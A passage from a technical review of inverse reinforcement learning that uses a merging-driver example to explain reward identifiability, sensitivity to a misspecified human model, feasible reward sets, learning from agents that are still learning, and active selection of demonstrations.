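| Probability in both cases | 54% | 39% | 7% |

The same holds in longer tasks, where doubling every reward doubles every Q-value. The ambiguity is harmless if a planner uses only the inferred reward, but it matters if an engineer adds a collision penalty from another source, because doubling the inferred reward halves the penalty's relative weight.

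Reward can also be moved between the possible next states without changing behaviour, as long as the average reward for each action stays the same. In the earlier example, a driver going for a gap received a reward of 3 if the gap stayed open and −3 if it closed, each with probability one half. Swapping the two rewards gives a driver who prefers the gap to close, but the average is still 0, so this driver goes for gaps exactly as often. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution.

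They prove that if β is known and the demonstrator follows either the Boltzmann or the maximum causal entropy model, the full policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Recorded trajectories also leave open the reward for anything the demonstrator could never reach. An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. If every merging driver yielded, an observer could conclude only that w is at least 1, whereas noisy drivers' error rate shows how much worse the other actions are. Similarly, when people compare pairs of trajectories, noisy answers can determine the reward more closely than perfect ones. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

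### Why equivalent rewards can disagree on a new road

No recording from the first road in the gap example could distinguish the original reward from the swapped one, but the two rewards lead to different choices if the merging driver moves to a road where gaps close 90% of the time. Under the original reward, going for a gap is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.4, so the driver should wait for the certain reward of 1. Under the swapped reward, going is worth +2.4, so a planner would go.

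Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem covers any true reward and any two environments that differ only in their transition probabilities. Whatever average immediate rewards we choose for the actions whose results differ, some reward function fits the behaviour in the first environment perfectly and produces those averages in the second. A perfect fit therefore guarantees nothing about the new environment. However, the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards, and when the probabilities change only slightly, rewards must be enormous for the change to have much effect. A prior that favours modest rewards therefore gives some protection that the theorem does not account for.

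Making the reward depend only on the state and the action rules out redistribution but does not solve the problem, as adding numbers to the earlier example of braking on ice shows. A driver approaching a queue can brake early, brake late or not brake. A collision gives a reward of −10 on the next step, and γ is 0.9. Late braking avoids a collision on a dry road but not on ice.

| Action | True immediate reward | Equivalent immediate reward | True Q-value, dry | True Q-value, ice | Q-value of the equivalent reward, dry or ice |
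|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake early | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Brake late | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Do not brake | 1 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The equivalent reward penalises the action that causes a collision on a dry road and gives no penalty for the collision itself. It is a shaped version of the true reward, with Φ equal to −10 in the collision state and the next state averaged over dry-road outcomes. On a dry road, both rewards give the same Q-values. On ice, a car that optimises the equivalent reward still brakes late and hits the queue.

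Ordinary shaping avoids this failure because its extra term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The failure comes from fixing that term in advance using the old transition probabilities.

| Change to the reward | Planning in the same environment | Planning where actions have different results |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping that follows the state actually reached | Harmless | Harmless if the discount factor is the same |
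| Shaping averaged over the old outcomes | Harmless | Can change the best action |
| Redistribution between next states | Harmless | Can change the best action |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless |
| Any change where the agent cannot go | Harmless | Can change the best action if the agent can now go there |

The same pattern holds for predictions of a noisy driver's behaviour, as long as β changes with the scale of the reward. An inferred reward can therefore be adequate for predicting traffic at the junction where engineers collected the data but useless for planning at another junction.

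### What a second environment adds

The braking example also suggests a remedy. The equivalent reward predicts that drivers will brake late on ice, but real drivers brake early, so recordings from icy roads would rule that reward out. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out when this remedy succeeds.

They begin by describing everything that one environment leaves open. For a maximum causal entropy agent with β = 1, the rewards that explain a policy π are exactly

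R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives one reward, and V is then the agent's softened value function under that reward. Counting shows why the freedom remains. With 100 states and three actions, a reward consists of 300 numbers, but the three probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 200 independent numbers. The remaining 100 are the values of the states.

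Behaviour depends on both an action's immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to, and a second environment can separate the two. Suppose a driver who ignores the future (γ = 0) has log-odds of 1.0 for pushing over yielding, and a second driver with the same reward and γ = 0.9 has log-odds of −0.8. The difference of −1.8 must equal 0.9 times the difference in value between the states that follow pushing and yielding. For the second driver, the value after pushing is therefore 2 lower than the value after yielding.

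Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "enough" means. Identification fails if shaping the true reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second can give the same new reward.

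The theorem also requires the observer to know both policies, both sets of transition probabilities, the discount factors and β. Drivers' discount factors are not known, so it is more practical to compare behaviour under different road conditions. The reward must still be the same in both conditions, but a driver on ice may want a larger gap for its own sake. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

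A trip with a fixed end can replace a second environment. At the last step, only a known final reward lies ahead, so the choice there reflects the immediate reward more directly than earlier choices do. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour on such a trip can determine the reward up to a constant when actions have predictable results and the reward does not change over time. In Cao and colleagues' restatement of the conditions, the trip must be long enough, and the possible routes must not force the agent into a fixed cycle. For example, a trip of d + 1 steps is enough if the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. But if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ in the other can leave its behaviour unchanged.

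Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also reduces the number of rewards that fit the behaviour. The proof that AIRL recovers the reward used this restriction and required deterministic transitions. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can still be identified with random transitions under two conditions. In each state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities must equal the number of possible next states. The states must also be linked in the way AIRL requires. A merging driver who can Yield, Hold or Push could satisfy the first condition if the other driver's response led to at most three outcomes, but real traffic has far more. The restriction is at least partly testable, since most policies do not fit any state-only reward.

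These results concern agents that follow the assumed model of choice. Even then, an agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any action, so it may happen to behave as though it had a goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore does not require a method to recognise constant rewards. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds a similar limit for agents whose choices are exact Bayesian updates, because behaviour determines relative incentives within a context but not their absolute level.

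### When the model of the driver is slightly wrong

Researchers disagree about whether a small error in the model of human choice causes only a small error in the inferred reward, partly because they measure "small" differently.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a model robust to a given error if inference with that model is guaranteed to return a reward within a distance ε of the true one. To measure the distance between two rewards, they replace each with its smallest equivalent under shaping and redistribution, scale the results to length 1, and take half the distance between them. This distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading because it can be large between a reward and its double, which rank every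 policy identically, and is small between rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, which rank policies in opposite orders.

The merging example has only one choice, so this means subtracting the mean from the three rewards and rescaling. The distance between w = 1 and w = 2 is then 0.12, and the distance between w = 0 and w = 2 is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The larger distance fits the behaviour, since a driver with w = 0 likes pushing best and one with w = 2 likes it least.

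Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. One of the parameters they consider is the discount factor. Suppose drivers use γ = 0.9 and the engineer assumes 0.91. Under the engineer's model, adding c[0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] to the reward is pure shaping, so the engineer cannot rule it out from the data for any c. With the correct discount factor, the same term equals shaping plus an extra 0.01cΦ(s′). If Φ is 1 in the state reached by pushing ahead, and c is 1,000, the extra term adds 10 to the reward for each push. An engineer who later corrected the discount factor in the planner but kept the inferred reward could get a very aggressive car.

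A method that favours small rewards would not return c = 1,000, and in the merging example, fixing the form of the reward excludes such terms. Skalse and Abate's analysis allows restrictions like these, but the engineer must then be right about them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure error in the human model by KL divergence and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They prove a severe negative result for continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a human who deviates arbitrarily little from the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible. But the construction is unrealistic because it changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data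 set and leaves almost identical actions alone. For example, a person might brake with exactly 31.7% of full force but almost never with 31.6%.

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at no less than some rate k, in both the real human and the model. In that case,

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/k) × average KL divergence

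so improving the human model lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a navigation example in which the assumption fails, but they argue that many natural biases satisfy it. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that the distance between parameters can misjudge how similar two rewards are, and that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems often lack.

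Ordinary inattention is enough to break the condition in the merging example. Under the earlier noise model, with 5% random choices and β = 1, an engineer who has unlimited data but assumes the plain formula will infer the following weights.

| True weight on closeness | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 20 | 3.64 |

The random choices keep mean closeness above 0.066 however cautious the drivers are, so the estimate can hardly exceed 3.6. The error is negligible for moderately cautious drivers but huge for very cautious ones, who appear more tolerant of close encounters than they are. The log-probability of a push levels off as w rises instead of continuing to fall, which violates log-concavity. At w = 20, the real and assumed probabilities differ by only about three percentage points, but the KL divergence is large because the plain model assigns almost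 no probability to a push. The example is therefore consistent both with Hong and colleagues' theorem and with the more pessimistic view that a model can look nearly right and still give a badly wrong reward.

The obvious response is to model the bias, which *Human irrationality (2021)* tests with simulated agents. When the inference uses the correct bias, irrational behaviour sometimes makes the reward easier to infer. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harms the inference more than the differences between biases do. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond its planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)* distinguishes two ways to improve the model, adding detail by hand and learning from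 data how the demonstrator chooses. The second has a deeper problem, although it seems to avoid guesswork.

### Can simplicity separate goals from biases?

An observer who does not know how people choose must infer both a person's reward and their planner. The planner, a term from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), is a function p that turns a reward R into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which is compatible with any reward, because for every R there is a planner that ignores it and returns π.

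The merging drivers have at least three explanations.

| Reward for Yield, Hold and Push | How drivers choose | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.66, −1.02 | They favour better actions (β = 1) | 54%, 39%, 7% |
| −1, −0.66, 1.02 | They favour worse actions (β = −1) | 54%, 39%, 7% |
| 0, 0, 0 | They follow a fixed habit | 54%, 39%, 7% |

Neither more data nor a second environment can help, because the planner can be adjusted to fit whatever the drivers do. Without further assumptions, a machine also cannot rule out a large loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for any policy, some reward makes the machine's loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

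Scientists usually escape this sort of difficulty by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any planner and reward that explain a policy can also generate it, so a description of the pair is at least about as long as the shortest description of the policy.
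2. A short addition to the policy's description produces a degenerate pair. One such pair has a zero reward and a planner that always returns the policy. Another rewards each action the person takes with 1 and every other action with 0, and has a planner that maximises immediate reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives changes no behaviour and adds very little length. The true explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

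The conclusion depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Even a short addition could matter under a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, because ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable. But the language determines which explanation needs the extra bits, so the preference would come from the choice of language and not from the person's behaviour.

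Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that describing human biases takes a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine or chocolate, and that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The main argument does not depend on this conjecture. Even if the true goals and biases are the shortest description of the behaviour, the degenerate explanations are about as simple, and if they are not the shortest, the degenerate explanations may be simpler.

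Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting the program's running time still leaves the zero reward among the best explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex rules out the standard degenerate pairs, but using one pair in some states and a different pair in the rest creates new degenerate pairs.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong. These judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone, and the practical question is how much an inference method has to assume.

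The uncontroversial assumption that drivers dislike collisions rules out both the explanation with reversed rewards and the one with zero reward. But it does not settle whether a driver who pushed ahead was impatient or had not seen the other car. A machine that adopts the driver's goals should copy the push in the first case and avoid it in the second. This ambiguity affects prediction less, since all the explanations of a known policy predict the same choices.

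In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) make a richer assumption about planning, that people choose between familiar routines instead of considering every possible sequence of actions. In their example, a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid reaches a landmark by first driving to a familiar workplace next to it, even when this is not the best route. Standard Bayesian IRL may infer that the driver enjoys the streets along the way. Their method weights each routine that could have produced the route by its probability.

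On Wikispeedia, a game in which players move between Wikipedia articles by following links, the method predicted players' goals much better than standard Bayesian IRL did. It also did better on the taxi grid when it was given only vague information about the driver's routines. These results show that the assumption is useful, but they do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method adds the sort of information about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Researchers can check the inferred goals in Wikispeedia because the targets are known, but they cannot look up the true weight that a driver gives to closeness. In general, the method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of states, which is another obstacle to using it in traffic.

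According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

Evidence from inside an agent might distinguish between explanations that its behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, whom she may want either to beat or to flatter by letting him win. She calls his bet. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident behaviour and calls when it is low, she wants him to win. Reading her procedure would reveal which she wants, but only if the observer knows that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. An engineer may be able to check this in a computer program, but interpreting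 a brain requires further assumptions. So does interpreting a driver's statement that they did not see the other car, since the driver may have reasons not to admit impatience.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An engineer can also accept the ambiguity and work with the whole feasible reward set. The inequalities from 2000 define this set for an optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace optimality with a declared limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. If demonstrator i loses at most εᵢ compared with the best policy, the reward must satisfy

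value of the best policy under R − value of demonstrator i under R ≤ εᵢ

for every i. The feasible set contains the rewards that meet all these conditions, and the method needs no Boltzmann formula.

Suppose the true w in the merging example is 0.75, so Hold is best, with a reward of 1.25. One driver always yields, earning 1, and another always pushes, earning 0.75. If the engineer declares limits of 0.3 for the first driver and 0.6 for the second, the limits imply w ≥ 0.7 and w ≤ 0.8 respectively. Hold is best throughout this range, so the engineer learns the best action even though neither driver took it.

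Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the declared limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the ideal policy, the remaining rewards are close to those that make the ideal policy optimal. A second theorem does not require near-optimal demonstrators, but their weaknesses must together rule out every badly wrong reward. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a substantial error while the bound on this method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

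The guarantees depend on the declared limits being correct. If the engineer declares 0.5 for the yielding driver and 0.2 for the pushing one, the feasible range becomes 0.5 to 0.6, which excludes the true value of 0.75, and the engineer cannot detect the mistake from the data. Setting the limits requires some knowledge of how well the drivers perform under a reward that nobody knows yet. If the reward is unrestricted, the feasible set still contains constant rewards, so the engineer also needs a rule for choosing from it.

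Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to use the set of feasible rewards in a new environment. Picking any feasible reward is optimistic, since it works only if the choice happens to be good. Preparing for the worst feasible reward can be too conservative and hard to compute. They prefer to average over the feasible rewards, which in Bayesian IRL means choosing a prior.

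Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual uninformative prior, which makes every reward within fixed limits equally likely, can still favour some policies over others. The merging example has a similar bias. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5, Yield is the best action with probability 80%, Hold with 10% and Push with 10%, before anyone has watched a driver. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose a prior that favours no policy in advance. They then plan with the centroid, or average, of the feasible rewards within a bounded region, and derive a formula for it that engineers can estimate from recordings alone.

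The boundary of the region still matters. If all the recorded drivers yield and the engineer caps w at 5, the feasible range is 1 to 5 and its centroid is 3. Suppose that on a new road, going ahead offers 6 units of progress at a closeness of 2, while yielding still earns 1. At w = 3, going ahead earns 0, so the car yields. If the engineer caps w at 3 instead, the centroid falls to 2, going ahead earns 2, and the car goes. Lazzati and Metelli choose their region so that no policy has an advantage, which is less arbitrary than a cap on w. However, this gives reckless policies the same initial weight as careful ones, which an engineer building a car would have good reason to avoid.

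## When the demonstrator or the observer explores

The methods so far assume that the demonstrator knows what each action leads to, and most also assume a fixed set of recordings. But drivers at an unfamiliar junction try things out, and engineers can choose what data to collect. The demonstrator can therefore explore while still learning, and the observer can explore by trying actions in an unknown environment or by choosing which situation to see demonstrated next.

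### How curiosity looks like preference

Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a fixed policy rules out a demonstrator who is still learning, though not one who has finished learning imperfectly.

Suppose a driver on a new route can merge early, for a reward of 1, or late, for a reward of 0. The driver already knows what merging early is like, so they merge late on seven of the first ten trips to learn how it compares, and merge early from then on. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 estimates the reward for merging early minus the reward for merging late as the logarithm of the number of early merges divided by the number of late merges.

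| Trips observed | Early | Late | Inferred advantage of merging early | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | −0.85 | 1 |
| 100 | 93 | 7 | 2.59 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 993 | 7 | 4.95 | 1 |

After ten trips, the observer infers that the driver prefers merging late. More data corrects the sign of the estimate, but its magnitude then grows past the true value without limit, because the driver has stopped merging late altogether and the model can fit this only with an ever stronger preference against it.

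*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) calls this kind of inference the inverse bandit problem. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards the player doesn't know. The player follows a strategy that bases each choice on past choices and their rewards, but the observer sees only the choices.

### What a learner's improvement reveals

Russell (1998) asked whether an observer could determine a reward function by watching an agent while it learns instead of afterwards. Jacq and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, proposed a version of this problem for MDPs in which the observer sees a series of improving policies and looks for the reward that explains the improvements.

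Suppose the learner improves by soft policy iteration. It computes the softened Q-values Q₁ of its current policy π₁, which include a bonus for randomness, and then switches to

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives Q₁(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + log Z(s). Substituting this into the equation that defines Q₁ gives

R(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + γ E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at s′ ] + log Z(s) − γ E[log Z(s′)]

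The observer can compute the first two terms from the two policies and the transition probabilities. The terms in Z remain unknown and have the same form as the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found for a single policy. An observer can therefore learn from a demonstrator who is still far from optimal, but the inferred reward may still fail on a new road.

Ramponi and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, consider a learner whose policy has adjustable parameters θ. If the learner follows the gradient of its expected total reward J, each update is

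θ_new = θ_old + α∇J(θ_old)

where α is the learning rate. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is linear in the weights, so the observer can find the weights that best explain the updates by least squares.

In the merging example, suppose a learner has one adjustable score per action and starts by choosing Yield, Hold and Push equally often. If w is 1.34 and α is 0.1, the first update lowers the score for Push by 0.041. An observer who sees this change can solve 0.1 × (1 − 5w/3)/3 = −0.041 to recover w ≈ 1.34, even though the learner was still choosing Push in a third of encounters.

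Nobody can read such scores from a human driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) removes the need for them by using a variant of behaviour cloning to estimate the changing policy from recorded trajectories. The method still assumes gradient updates with a small, known learning rate. Knowing the rate matters because doubling it changes the updates exactly as doubling the reward does. There is also little reason to think that drivers learn by following a gradient.

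### Estimating rewards from a bandit player

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that the moment when a player gives up on an option can reveal how bad the option is. One of the strategies they study is successive elimination. The player tries every remaining option in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls too far below the best average. With T rounds in total and n tries of each option, the player drops an option when the shortfall reaches

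2C = 2√(2 log T / n)

The observer knows this rule and can therefore estimate an option's shortfall from the round in which it disappears. With 1,000 rounds, an option that disappears after 100 tries is worse than the best by about 0.74, and one that disappears after 400 tries is worse by about 0.37. Guo and colleagues construct a similar estimator for players who always choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward.

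They also prove that no method can do much better. The error in an option's estimated reward shrinks at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the player tried it. Efficient players try bad options only about log T times in T rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million reduces the smallest achievable error for those options by a factor of only 1.4. An observer can learn more easily from players who explore more and so earn less reward.

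A player who chooses at random for a fixed period and then commits to the option with the best average reveals which option they think is best, but nothing about the size of the differences between options. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a broader negative result. They assume only that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed choice goes to zero. An observer can then predict the best action well by guessing the learner's last action, but cannot in general recover the rest of the reward. For example, a learner who always chooses the same action would have no regret if that action were much better than the others, or if all the actions were equally good.

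This is compatible with the positive result of Guo and colleagues, whose observer knows the player's exact strategy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also get a positive result, but they assume instead that the learner's reward estimates converge to the truth while its choices stay Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β. The ordinary calculation from choice frequencies then recovers the rewards in the long run, up to an added constant, because early mistakes become a negligible share of the data. The driver who stopped merging late doesn't satisfy this assumption, which is why a thousand trips made that estimate worse. The error bound also grows as the rarest action becomes less likely, which is a problem for dangerous manoeuvres that drivers almost never choose.

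Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim to recover what the player currently believes instead of the true rewards. They study players who choose each option with approximately the probability that it is the best one. In one version,

probability of option a = Φ( (μₐ − κ) / σₐ )

where μₐ is the player's estimate of the option's reward, σₐ is its uncertainty, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. The uncertainty depends on how often the player has tried each option and not on the rewards received, so an observer who knows the player's prior and the noise in the rewards can compute it. Inverting Φ then gives the difference between any two estimates.

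The inversion works only while the player is undecided. With two options, each with σ = 0.5, a player who chooses the better-looking one 70% of the time has estimates that differ by 0.52, and an error of one percentage point in that probability changes the inferred difference by about 0.03. If the player chooses it 99% of the time, the same error changes the inferred difference by about 0.27.

Estimating the probabilities also takes many observations. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues let the player update its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so that the observer could count frequencies between updates. A real driver's beliefs would change long before 500 merges. Still, beliefs are the right thing to estimate when predicting traffic, because a driver who wrongly thinks a gap is safe will still try to enter it.

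### Exploring to find out what actions do

An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot work out the feasible reward set exactly. Suppose a perfectly rational driver always waits, for a reward of 1, instead of going for a gap that earns 3 if it stays open and −c if it closes. If the gap stays open with probability p, waiting is optimal only when

1 ≥ 3p − c(1 − p), and therefore c ≥ (3p − 1)/(1 − p)

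The driver's behaviour implies that c is at least 1 if p = 0.5 and at least 7 if p = 0.8. An observer who does not know which value of p is correct has learned little about how much the driver minds a closing gap.

The observer can estimate p by going for gaps. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees an estimate within ε of p, with a chance of failure of at most δ, after

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

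attempts. For a 5% chance of failure, this is 185 attempts for an error of 0.1 and 738 for an error of 0.05. With 100 states, three actions and two possible outcomes per action, estimating every probability to within 0.1 takes about 141,000 attempts, if the observer can start in any state at will.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without that ability. Their algorithm, AceIRL, has to travel to a state before it can learn anything there:

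1. Use the data so far to compute a range of plausible transition probabilities and demonstrator policies.
2. Work out how much the inferred reward could vary within those ranges.
3. Plan a policy that visits the places where this uncertainty matters most.
4. Follow it, record where the actions lead and what the demonstrator would do there, and narrow the ranges.
5. Repeat until the possible error is below a chosen tolerance.

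In the worst case, AceIRL needs about as many samples as a method that can start anywhere, and this number grows with the number of state-action pairs and with 1/ε². Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee requires a perfectly rational demonstrator. With such a demonstrator, a single observation in each state would be enough to learn a best action.

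### Choosing which demonstration to ask for

When a person's time is scarce, an engineer can ask for demonstrations where they will be most useful, which may be in unfamiliar situations. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the feasible reward set if they spend enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and the declared limit on their performance is tight enough.

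In Bayesian IRL, the engineer can calculate in advance how much a demonstration τ from starting state s₀ should reveal about the reward. The expected information gain is

E[ log P(τ | R, s₀) − log P(τ | s₀, D) ]

where the average runs over rewards R from the current posterior and over the demonstrations each would produce. The gain is large when the plausible rewards predict different behaviour. If w = 1 and w = 2 are equally likely in the merging example, one more encounter is worth about 0.09 bits, out of the one bit needed to decide between them. Watching the same driver on an empty road is worth nothing, because closeness is zero there and both hypotheses predict the same choices.

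A simpler rule is to request demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict, but this can fail completely. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave, where every action has the same result. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses at random there, so the rule selected the jail every time and produced no useful information. Choosing by expected information gain led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

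An engineer who wants a safe policy may not need to know the whole reward. ActiveVaR, which Brown, Cui and Niekum introduced in 2018, selects by the risk of regret, the value lost by following the machine's current policy instead of the best one:

score(s) = a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, of V*(s) − Vπ(s) under the posterior

The machine queries the state with the highest score. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. An agent makes two choices in a row, the first worth +2 or −2 and the second +10 or −10, without knowing which action is which. With γ = 0.9, ActiveVaR queries the first choice, because regret from there includes the possible losses from both. This lowers the expected regret to 9.5, whereas querying the second choice would have lowered it to 1.

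Their own method, PAC-EIG, seeks a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. It measures the value lost by a single action, V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)), so that later mistakes do not count against earlier states. For each alternative action, it classifies the current choice as correct, approximately correct or incorrect, with the boundary for incorrect at ε(1 − γ). It then requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about these classifications.

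The guarantee rests on three steps:

1. If no policy meets the PAC condition, then in at least one state the current action has a substantial probability of being incorrect.
2. The same action also has a substantial probability of being optimal. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so watching one there yields at least a fixed amount of information.
3. The initial uncertainty about the classifications is finite, so the process must end.

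With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

4 log(3) |S|² |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ / ( δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² )

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with a noisy demonstrator. The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β.

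The bound is far too loose for planning a study. For a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about nine trillion demonstrations. In simulation, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition on such grids within 50 single-action demonstrations. Without this weighting, PAC-EIG did only about as well as ActiveVaR and as choosing by information about the reward. On 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods, despite its conceptual flaw.

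### Active learning in Lunar Lander

These selection rules need a posterior over Q-values or policies, so Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined them with QVIRL. On small grids, QVIRL learned almost as quickly as a method that sampled from the true posterior. AVRIL, whose posterior is too narrow, stopped improving after about ten queries.

They then tried Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. The algorithm began with one complete demonstration. For each query, it chose one of 100 candidate starting states taken from other demonstrations and received ten steps of the demonstrator's behaviour from that state. Averaged over ten runs, both ActiveVaR and selection by information about the reward did substantially better than random selection.

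This extends active IRL well beyond grids, but the demonstrator was a trained network that chose its actions by the Boltzmann formula, and QVIRL was given the correct β. A person taking over a spacecraft in mid-descent would need a moment to orient themselves, and a ten-step demonstration might consist mostly of that adjustment.

### Exploring on a public road

Watching drivers who are still learning adds no danger, so engineers can do it on any road where they are allowed to record traffic. Guo and colleagues' result means that encouraging drivers to experiment would produce better estimates, but it would also add danger, because the extra data would come from bad merges.

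If exploratory actions could endanger anyone, a car should use a simulator or a closed track to learn transition probabilities. No engineer could justify having a car attempt 738 doubtful gaps on a motorway to learn how often they close. On public roads, the car can still learn from manoeuvres that it would make anyway and that its safety filter allows.

Requests for demonstrations should also mostly be made in a simulator. The Lunar Lander test used a version of the game that could be reset to any chosen state, which is impossible with real traffic. ActiveVaR also selects states where a mistake might have serious consequences. An engineer could safely show people recorded scenes instead and ask what they would do, but Bajgar, Gould and colleagues argue that driving for a while in a simulator is more natural than labelling unrelated snapshots.

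A simulator is more useful for asking people what they want than for learning how traffic behaves, because its traffic follows its designers' assumptions. If they assumed that gaps close half the time, a car that explores in the simulator will learn that same probability. Engineers first have to estimate such probabilities from real recordings, and those recordings contain few examples of the gaps that careful drivers declined.

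## Guarantees for acting on an uncertain reward

A car has to act before engineers know the reward exactly, however carefully they choose their data. Suppose an automated car in the motorway lane takes the inferred reward as its own objective, and the posterior probability is 80% for w = 0.5 and 20% for w = 2.

| Action | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 2 | Average | Average over the worst 20% |
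|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Push | 1.5 | −3 | 0.6 | −3 |

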